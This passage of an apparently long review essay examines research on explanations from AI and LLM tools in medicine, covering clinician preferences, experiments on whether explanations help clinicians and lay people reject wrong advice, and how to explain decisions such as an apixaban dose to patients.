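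These studies are too small to compare professions reliably. The US survey mostly reflects the views of nurses, and Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians, all hospital specialists.

### Do the findings apply to generative models?

| Study | Participants | System under discussion | Part played by generative models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Wang | 32 US clinical workers | Predictor of death in hospital | GPT-4 wrote one of the four explanations |
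| Fong and colleagues | 28 mental-health experts | Classifier of psychosis risk | LLMs rewrote the interviews and wrote summaries |
| Rahman and colleagues | 14 Australian doctors and nurses | Alerts about deterioration | None |
| Mingels and colleagues | 8 Dutch clinicians, 8 AI experts | Documents about a prediction model | None, though one clinician had used chatbots |
| Cadena-Yanez and colleagues | 41 Spanish health professionals | AI systems in general | No particular model |
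| Röber and colleagues | 11 Dutch clinicians | Toy example | None |

Clinicians' requests for relevant patient facts, medical evidence, known limits and brevity probably also apply to LLMs, because they come from the demands of clinical work. Other requests are harder to meet for an LLM. The developer of a mortality predictor can describe the patients in its training data, but an LLM learns from trillions of tokens of text that don't correspond to any defined group of patients. A single performance figure is also less informative for an LLM, since the same model may be good at apixaban doses and poor at rare skin diseases. A hospital could instead measure the model's error rate on its own patients for each kind of question.

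Testing the tool by changing an input is also less reliable, because an LLM can give different doses for identical requests. If a doctor changes the patient's age once and gets a different dose, the difference may be due to chance.

Clinicians like written reasons best, but this preference calls for the most caution because an LLM can write reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The LLM also writes both the answer and the explanation, so the boundary between them is harder for clinicians to see than it is with a predictor.

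### What satisfaction scores leave out

Researchers usually evaluate explanations by asking people about them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková et al., 2025) covers 82 user studies published up to May 2024, only four of which used text data. Thirty-three of the 82 studies measured understanding, 30 measured trust and 11 measured satisfaction, while 23 measured how well people performed the task. Only two measured reliance, defined in the review as willingness to hand control to the machine.

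Seventeen of those 33 studies measured understanding only through participants' own reports. Only one of the 82 studies measured whether the explanation was faithful to the model. Many samples were also small, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies.

A satisfaction score can reflect many things besides the quality of the explanation. In one study in the review, people who were easily satisfied in general were more satisfied with the explanations. In another, satisfaction was higher when the model was more accurate. In a third, experts could easily read the charts without understanding how the model worked.

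*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how little ratings reveal about decisions. Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases, with predictions of whether the patient needed a hospital bed. They rated three kinds of explanation on how understandable they were and how much they helped with the decision. They preferred a chart of Shapley values because it was simple. Pairs of clinicians who rated the same cases agreed poorly, and ratings of one of the three methods varied with specialty and experience.

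Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Even if they accepted every correct one, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, so some of this agreement may have been reasonable. The clinicians did not record their own decision before seeing the prediction, so the study can't show how often the prediction or its explanation changed their minds.

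## Do explanations help people make better medical decisions?

Clinicians' ratings of explanations can't show whether the explanations improve their decisions. Researchers need to compare people who see advice with an explanation to people who see the same advice without one. They also need separate results for right and wrong advice. If an explanation makes people follow every recommendation more often, their average accuracy will rise whenever the model is usually right, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

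### A biased model and its heat maps

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. The AI model they tested does not generate text. Each clinician saw nine written cases, two of them without AI, according to HealthDay News (2023). Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

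In the other cases, the prediction came from a standard model or from one with a systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the model. Healthcare Dive reported that the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps reduced that loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

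The heat maps contained the information clinicians needed, but they didn't help. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for patients over 80 highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. This is much like finding out that a model based the apixaban dose on age alone. The maps may not have helped because a heat map shows which areas influenced the model's output but not how.

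Later experiments with image models found small gains or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), which tested 76 dermatologists, adding explanations in dermatologists' own terms to plain AI support raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists and fell for 20.

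### 101 radiologists and three kinds of advice

An LLM can explain its diagnosis in sentences, which might be easier to check than a coloured patch. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, which combine a short description with at least one CT or MRI image. They typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

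A control group of 24 worked without an LLM. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with any errors left in.

| Format | Radiologists | What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | Five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
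| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | One diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it | 80% | 12.2 points |

The gain of 12.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2. Step-by-step reasons also beat the standard answer by 7.2 points and the differential diagnosis by 9.7, and both differences were significant. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so the best format could not have been identified from their ratings.

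Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes. They did not test whether the written steps described how GPT-4 had reached its diagnosis.

### One case in twenty

The advice each group received differed in accuracy as well as format. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were right in 80% of the 20 cases and its standard answers in 75%, a difference of one case. That case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. GPT-4's first choice in the differential diagnosis was right in three fewer cases than its step-by-step answer, which could explain the whole gap between the differential diagnosis and step-by-step groups.

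Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of correctness in two ways, with conflicting results. In a regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasons still did better than both other formats. They then looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy on these cases was 77.6% without support, 89.6% with the standard answer, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons. The advantage of step-by-step reasons was no longer statistically significant.

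The second comparison is fairer, but judging by the percentages, it rests on only eight cases, and the radiologists did well on those even without help. Spitzer and colleagues point out that it leaves out the cases where support made the most difference. Neither analysis establishes how much of the 12.2 points came from the explanations.

Another adjustment, for decision time and text length, reduced the gain over the control group to 4.6 points. This adjustment may be too strict, since an explanation could help by leading people to think longer about the advice.

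The experiment used only 20 cases, with one GPT-4 text per format for each, so it compared three particular sets of 20 texts. Recruiting more radiologists would make the averages more precise but wouldn't show whether the three formats would rank the same way on other cases. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

### Following wrong diagnoses

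The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's. Where there is a range, one end is for cases with a correct explanation and the other for cases with an incorrect one. For the differential diagnosis, only the first entry counts.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
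| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step reasons followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those given almost no explanation, and less often only than those given a differential diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it slightly more often if the explanation contained errors (94.0%) than if it didn't (90.8%). That would be surprising if they were judging the diagnosis by checking the reasoning. The step-by-step format seems to have made them more likely to accept correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice.

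The high figures for the differential diagnosis are surprising, because doctors are taught to consider several possibilities to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other diagnoses. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

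The wrong diagnoses also came from different cases in each group, and some may have been more plausible than others. Because the radiologists gave no answer before seeing the advice, some who were counted as following a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own.

*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (2021), an older trial of a program that was not an LLM, found a similar pattern. Physicians who saw a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses were right in 57.4% of cases, compared with 56.3% for those who didn't. When the list included the correct diagnosis, physicians who saw it did better (84% against 73%), and when it didn't, they did worse (31% against 39%). Neither difference was significant, but they show how an average can hide two opposite effects.

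### Written reasons and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured these two effects directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a study of 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The lay participants learned the usual warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then had to tell it from harmless moles in 12 photographs. They judged each photograph with and without the prediction of an image classifier, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Each participant saw the prediction in one of four forms:

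- the prediction with a confidence figure
- the prediction with a heat map of the photograph
- the prediction with three similar images that had the same label
- the prediction with reasons written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images

The classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the classifier's label, right or wrong, and asked it for visible reasons to support that label. Its text therefore justified the label but could not show what had caused the classifier's prediction. The researchers also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which they admit may have made it sound more confident.

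The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Form of advice | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

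Forms of advice that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This pattern suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the classifier. If the explanations had helped people tell good predictions from bad ones, the forms of advice with larger gains would have had smaller losses.

Compared with the bare prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference is significant by itself, but the combined swing of 11.3 points is. From these figures, written reasons would give better average accuracy than the bare prediction as long as the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time:

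6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

This assumes that people would follow a less accurate classifier just as readily. It also assumes that a missed melanoma is no worse than a false alarm, which is a poor assumption in medicine. Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. For melanomas, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant.

Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the classifier was right, written reasons they rated poor still improved lay people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poor similar images did. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, so a lay person who has just learned this has little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

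*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied lay people reading radiology reports. For some tasks, their first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but they switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation of that prediction. An explanation can apparently make people reconsider the evidence, even if it supports the wrong conclusion.

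### Physicians had few right answers to lose

The physicians had a harder task because they had to name up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without a list of options or the patient's history. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, no form of advice changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians, unlike lay people, can resist wrong predictions.

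Physicians' accuracy rose a lot when the AI was right and fell very little when it was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, correctly reports that accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. The paper's supplement mentions a drop, but the figure behind it, 34.9 points, is the difference between the change in accuracy when the AI was right and the change when it was wrong.

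Steady accuracy is still weak evidence that the physicians resisted bad advice. Each of them saw only two or three wrong predictions. If they were right by themselves in 11.5% of those cases, the whole group had only about 45 correct diagnoses that bad advice could have overturned, spread over four forms of advice. Accuracy also stayed the same when a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Since nearly nine in ten of their unaided diagnoses were wrong, most instances of following bad advice would not have lowered accuracy.

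Physicians and medical students did the same task, so differences in difficulty can't explain differences between the two groups. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences were significant.

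But this measure also counts people who found the images too hard. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two images would get both wrong 78% of the time and would probably be classified as deferential. The results fit the idea that expertise protects people, but a task on which physicians start with 70 or 80% accuracy would test that idea much better.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, emphasises that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. It raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written reasons, but this difference was not significant. Written reasons did help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can refer the patient to a specialist.

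### Who should go first?

Half of the participants in each group judged the photograph alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The other half saw the advice from the start. The researchers then hid the advice and asked them to reconsider.

Whether the advice came first made almost no difference to final accuracy, with gaps of 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 for physicians, neither significant. But more people were deferential when it did. Among lay people, the deferential share rose by 8.4 points on average, which was not significant. The largest increase among physicians, 19.0 points, was in the group given written reasons.

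The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, or about 19 per condition, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. That is too little evidence for Columbia DBMI's conclusion that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The experiment may also have understated the harm of early advice, since doctors in ordinary practice don't usually hide the advice and think again.

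There is also an argument for showing advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The better order therefore depends on how often the model is right and how much harm its errors do.

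### Half the weight for the AI

Advice can influence experts even without an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI system that detects and counts cells. They did half of each session under time pressure.

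A common way to measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate is its weight:

w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI estimates 10%, and the pathologist settles on 20%. The weight is (20 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used 25% as the cut-off for a correct assessment because one kind of DNA test needs at least that percentage of tumour cells. If the true figure is 30%, moving halfway toward the AI's estimate has changed the pathologist's assessment from right to wrong.

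Overall, AI support made the experts' estimates more accurate. But in about 7% of the assessments with AI (roughly 40 out of 560), a wrong AI estimate led an expert to move from the right side of the cut-off to the wrong side. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to information one has been shown. But giving a second opinion half the weight can be reasonable if it is independent and about as reliable as one's own. It becomes a problem when the expert gives a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. Some of the 7% may also be ordinary variation, because no group estimated the images twice without AI.

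Time pressure increased the AI's influence on experts' estimates. It didn't make experts change right estimates to wrong ones more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

### Formats that change trust but not accuracy

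In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied both the explanation and the reliability of the advice. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a prototype of a conversational AI system. In each of 40 cases, they had up to 90 seconds with the patient's details before they saw the AI's diagnosis. They could then open an explanation in the form of a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text before choosing one of three diagnoses.

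| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per case | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

The format significantly affected time and trust, but not accuracy. Physicians trusted highlighted text most and tables least, though they were about equally accurate with both.

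The accuracy result is weak evidence about explanations in general, because the physicians made only 31 mistakes in 880 decisions, which left hardly any room for improvement, and every group received an explanation. Comparing the two levels of AI reliability is more informative. When the AI made more errors, the physicians' trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72 and they took 14 seconds longer per case, but their accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%. They evidently noticed the bad advice and mostly rejected it on cases they could solve themselves.

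### Can the reader check the reason?

The experiments are too different for a direct comparison of their results.

| Experiment | Participants | Explanation | Own answer before the advice? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Heat maps | Only on separate cases | Almost no protection against a biased model |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Differential diagnosis or step-by-step reasons | No | Step-by-step reasons raised accuracy, but did not help against wrong advice |
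| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | Heat maps, similar images or written reasons | Half of them | Written reasons increased both gains and losses |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | The same | Half of them | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Chu and colleagues | 22 general practitioners | Four visual formats | No, but time alone with the case | Different time and trust, same accuracy |
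| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | None | At least two weeks earlier | Not tested |

Expertise, order and format each explain part of the pattern. Lay people lost more than physicians, early advice had more influence, and radiologists followed wrong diagnoses most often when those diagnoses were at the top of a list. But expertise alone can't explain the pattern, since a biased model also misled the clinicians in Jabbour's study.

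A likely fourth factor is whether the reader can check the model's reason more easily than they can solve the case. Checking is easier for the apixaban dose, because even a doctor who has forgotten the dosing criteria can compare the model's reasons with the drug label.

Checking an explanation such as "the border is irregular", however, takes much the same skill as diagnosing the mole, because the person must judge whether the border is irregular enough to matter. A lay person without that skill can't use the explanation to test the diagnosis, so it only makes the diagnosis more persuasive. A radiologist can partly check an explanation by looking for each finding on the scan, but if they misread the scan in the same way as the model, the explanation will seem correct.

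In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on people who had no knowledge to check them against. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial graphs, a task with no medical content. Highlighting showed which part of each graph the AI had used, but for some participants it was only 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants did worse at 70% than with fully correct highlighting, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's decisions much better than chance.

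Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so people given faulty explanations couldn't rely on their own sense of whether they had understood the AI. A patient reading an LLM's reasons for a diagnosis may have the same problem.

Being able to check an explanation doesn't help if people don't check it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study presumably knew that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, and the doctors in the CORA study who gave up right answers had the cited passages on their screens. None of the experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check, so this account remains a hypothesis. A good test would give every group the same advice, half of it wrong, with reasons that take either seconds or minutes to verify, and would record each person's answer before and after seeing the advice.

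### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is for doctors to record their own judgment before they see the advice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, this reduced deference but did not improve final accuracy. The physicians in the CORA study also answered first, but many still abandoned correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

It lets a hospital measure how often the advice corrects mistakes and how often it causes them, and the doctor knows to look closely at the explanation when there is a disagreement.

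Zewe describes a variation in which the doctor gives a hypothesis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. This would avoid simply confirming the doctor's view, but the experiment didn't test this variation. The results for the differential diagnosis are a reason for caution, although those radiologists saw the list before committing to an answer.

Hospitals can also look at the conditions in which staff use the advice. Time pressure made pathologists rely more on the AI, so a tool that performed well in an unhurried trial may cause larger errors on a busy ward. A trial that gives participants unlimited time, as Spitzer's did, can't detect this.

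None of these measures helps much when the doctor and the model make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to investigate. For high-risk drugs, it may therefore be safer to require a check against the label every time.

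## What do patients need explained?

A doctor can compare a dose with the drug label, but most patients have never read the label and might not know which of its rules apply to them. Sometimes a clinician who has used a model explains the decision to the patient, but at other times the patient asks a chatbot directly and nobody with medical training sees the answer.

### Informed consent

Clinicians need the patient's informed consent before most treatments. To give it, the patient has to understand the condition, the options (including no treatment), the risks and benefits of each, and the reasons for the clinician's advice. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, an experiment on how patients rate medical consultations, uses a similar list for explaining a diagnosis, which also includes the other possible diagnoses and how well the medication works.

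The 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg has atrial fibrillation. The options are apixaban, another anticoagulant such as warfarin, or no anticoagulant. The main risk without treatment is stroke, and the main risk with it is bleeding. This is all the same whether the doctor found the dose on the label or asked an LLM, so it is debatable whether the patient also needs to hear about the LLM.

### Should the doctor mention the model?

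*Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) examines four arguments for a duty to tell patients:

- The model's errors put patients at risk.
- Using it without their knowledge violates their rights.
- The information is material, meaning that it could affect a patient's decision.
- Respect for patients' autonomy requires it.

An opposing argument appeals to consistency. Mello and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors don't usually discuss automatic ECG readers, rule-based risk scores or summaries from a medical reference service, although these also affect treatment. A doctor who asks an LLM for the apixaban dose and then confirms it on the label has done something very similar. Describing every tool would also leave less time to discuss the risks of stroke and bleeding.

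The comparison is weaker when the doctor can't easily check the advice. Suppose an LLM suggests a rare disease the doctor hadn't considered, and the doctor recommends an invasive test because of it. The patient might reasonably want to know where the idea came from before agreeing to the test. Leaving the final decision to the doctor doesn't remove the risk, because in experiments wrong advice has led specialists to give up correct answers.

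People also disagree about whether routine use of AI requires consent. Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* criticises a paper that would require consent only if AI makes independent decisions or clinicians depart from its accepted uses. That paper assumes that patients implicitly consent to whatever is standard. The article argues that this standard rests on unethical uses of AI, and that informed consent should cover any AI that clinicians use systematically in patient care. A practice can be common without patients having agreed to it, but that doesn't settle how much they would gain from hearing about each use.

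Some institutions have already decided that patients should be told when AI is used. CPSA's *When using AI, what does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (2026), guidance from the physicians' regulator in Alberta, Canada, requires disclosure even if AI only takes notes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, UC San Diego Health adds a notice to messages drafted by a model and names the physician who reviewed and edited them. Its AI committee hesitated to add the notice because doctors already use other shortcuts and it might worry patients.

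Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by Medical Economics (2025), favours "proportionate transparency", which seems the most sensible approach. A single sentence about the model takes almost no time. A longer conversation makes sense if the doctor relied on advice that was hard to verify and the patient could act on what they learn, for example by asking for a second opinion.

Patients rarely need to know how the model computed its output. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes Ploug and Holm's view that patients should be able to contest a decision. To do that, they need to know how the system used their personal data, whether it might be biased, how well it performs and how much it contributed to the decision. A hospital could answer these questions without tracing the model's computation, although it would have to measure the model's performance on its own patients.

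Patients seem to care how much the model contributes to a decision. Most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to their care if human oversight remains, according to *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026). Patients in a study by Sassi (2026) also wanted physicians to make the final decision, and 28 of them (78%) feared that AI would make care less personal. They knew little about how such systems work and asked for simple material such as leaflets. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling patients clearly which part is the algorithm's estimate and which is the clinician's recommendation.

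### The same dose explained to a patient

For the doctor, one sentence was enough: the patient meets all three criteria, and the label requires two. The patient needs something more like this:

> Your heartbeat is irregular, which can lead to a stroke. This medicine lowers that risk, but it can make you bleed more easily. You take half the usual dose because of your age, your low weight and your kidney test. Don't stop taking it or change the dose without asking us. Get help at once if you have heavy bleeding, black stools, a bad fall or sudden weakness on one side.

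This version leaves out the thresholds and adds what the drug is for and what the patient should do. It also explains why a neighbour takes twice as much, which is likely to worry the patient. To mention the model, the doctor could add, "A computer program suggested this dose, and I checked it against the official instructions."

Adding the model's token probabilities to a patient's explanation would probably make it worse. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, warns that too much technical information can overwhelm patients, who then defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests explaining what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is in practical terms, its main limits and the alternatives. The clinician could then test the explanation by checking whether the patient can answer questions on those points.

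### Do doctors and patients want different explanations?

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient group reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones. For apixaban, the three kinds might be:

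- **Causal:** "You take the lower dose because of your age, weight and kidney test."
- **Mechanistic:** "Your kidneys remove part of the drug. When they work slowly, more of it stays in your blood, and you bleed more easily."
- **Counterfactual:** "If you weighed 65 kg and your kidney test were normal, you would take the full dose."

Research on automated buildings suggests one possible reason for the difference. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), people preferred counterfactual explanations when they wanted to change the situation and causal ones when they were short of time. Patients often want to change something, and doctors are often in a hurry. This is only a guess about medicine, because the participants were dealing with matters such as a locked meeting room.

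An earlier bachelor's thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024), found somewhat different results using the case of a slow-growing brain tumour. The patient group preferred long mechanistic explanations, while the doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall. Patients wanted to understand the illness and treatment options, while doctors asked about background knowledge and competing diagnoses.

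Doctors may also want explanations more than patients do because of their role. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that patients already rely on doctors for decisions about their health, so trusting another expert source is not new to them. Doctors are often accountable for the decision and may have to explain it to the patient.

Timing can matter as much as the type of explanation. In a 2021 experiment, 80 students played patients of a simulated AI system that first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, then changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease after weeks of worsening symptoms. Giving students reasons and a chart of probabilities each week kept their satisfaction and trust from falling when the diagnosis changed. A general introduction to the system didn't prevent the fall, but it gave students a better idea afterwards of why the diagnosis had changed.

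In a second experiment, with 113 students, written reasons alone did no better than no explanation. Adding charts or similar cases raised satisfaction, but only while the diagnosis was in doubt. The researchers noted that this is when real patients might abandon the system or seek a second opinion. But keeping patients satisfied isn't always good for them, because someone who has been getting worse for weeks may well need a second opinion.

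### Feeling informed and being informed

Patients can prefer an explanation without understanding it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Participants read about invented patients whose risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer came from QCancer, a risk calculator that does not generate text. For some patients, they saw a chart of Shapley values. For others, they saw a chart or text showing how the risk would change if one fact at a time took a healthy value.

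The public felt they understood the text best, rating their understanding of it at 6.6 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the Shapley chart and 5.5 for the other chart. Rago and colleagues then asked what the percentages in the explanation meant and offered four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Judging by the reported odds, the public chose correctly about 32% of the time for Shapley values and 24% for the single changes. Medical students chose correctly about 24% and 39% of the time. Of these four results, only the 39% was reliably better than guessing.

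Most participants could still name the factor with the largest percentage, so they apparently knew how to read the ranking but not what the numbers meant. For a 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%, the text attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to age. The figures for all six factors added up to 108 points. The total can exceed the predicted risk because each figure comes from changing only one fact, but a patient could easily mistake the figures for shares of the total risk.

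The same example shows how a counterfactual can mislead. Without the difficulty swallowing, the predicted risk would be only about 1%. But a medicine that made swallowing easier would not lower this patient's chance of having cancer, because the difficulty is a possible sign of cancer, not its cause. The counterfactual correctly describes how the prediction would change, but it is useless as health advice. Patients who like counterfactuals because they want to change something are especially likely to misread it.

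### Readable and friendly text

Many patients need simpler language. Ankolekar cites a report that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. A common measure of reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The apixaban explanation above has 71 words, 5 sentences and 91 syllables, which gives a grade of about 5. Changing "half the usual dose" to "twice the usual dose" would leave the grade the same, so the formula doesn't measure whether a text is safe.

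Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, used this measure on answers to 50 medical questions. The original answers, which experts wrote for US government health websites, had an average grade of 11.5. The table gives the grades for two models.

| Text | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| Model's own answer when told to show empathy | 10.0 | 11.3 |
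| Model's rewritten version of the original answer | 10.3 | 13.2 |

Without special instructions, both models' answers were harder to read than the experts'. Barone and colleagues emphasise how much rewriting improved readability, but they mostly compare the rewritten versions with the models' own answers. GPT-5's rewritten version was only about one grade level easier to read than the experts' text, and Claude's was harder.

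Patients still strongly preferred the rewritten answers. They rated the originals between 2.1 and 2.5 out of 5 for trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone, and the rewritten versions between 4.2 and 4.9. Experts rated the rewritten answers less favourably. They gave the version by Med-PaLM, a medical model, 3.5 for precision, compared with 5.0 for the original, while patients gave the Med-PaLM version 4.7 for trust.

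The expert scores deserve little weight because their spread suggests only two raters, and the paper describes the expert assessment as simulated in one place and human in another. But if the gap held up, it would be worrying, because patients would be trusting a less precise text more.

Barone and colleagues also used software to check whether the rewritten answers kept the original meaning, and found high similarity. They acknowledge that this check can miss a wrong dose or an omitted detail. A clinician who approves a rewritten letter should therefore compare the doses, dates and warnings with the original before reviewing the style.

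Other studies of model-written text for patients also report good ratings. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 participants compared medical notes with AI explanations of them. They preferred the explanation in 70% of 270 responses and the original note in 21%. Their preference was weaker for explanations written for a child or a teenager. They answered 98.1% of factual questions correctly, so the text was evidently easy to follow, but we can't tell from that score alone how much it improved on the notes.

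In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026), patients who received an AI summary in everyday language before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions with the doctor. This is useful even if it doesn't lead to better decisions, because patients who have read a summary can spend the consultation on their own questions.

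### When the patient asks a chatbot

No clinician has checked the answer a patient gets from a chatbot. The melanoma experiment with lay people suggests that reasons do little to protect people from wrong answers if they can't test those reasons.

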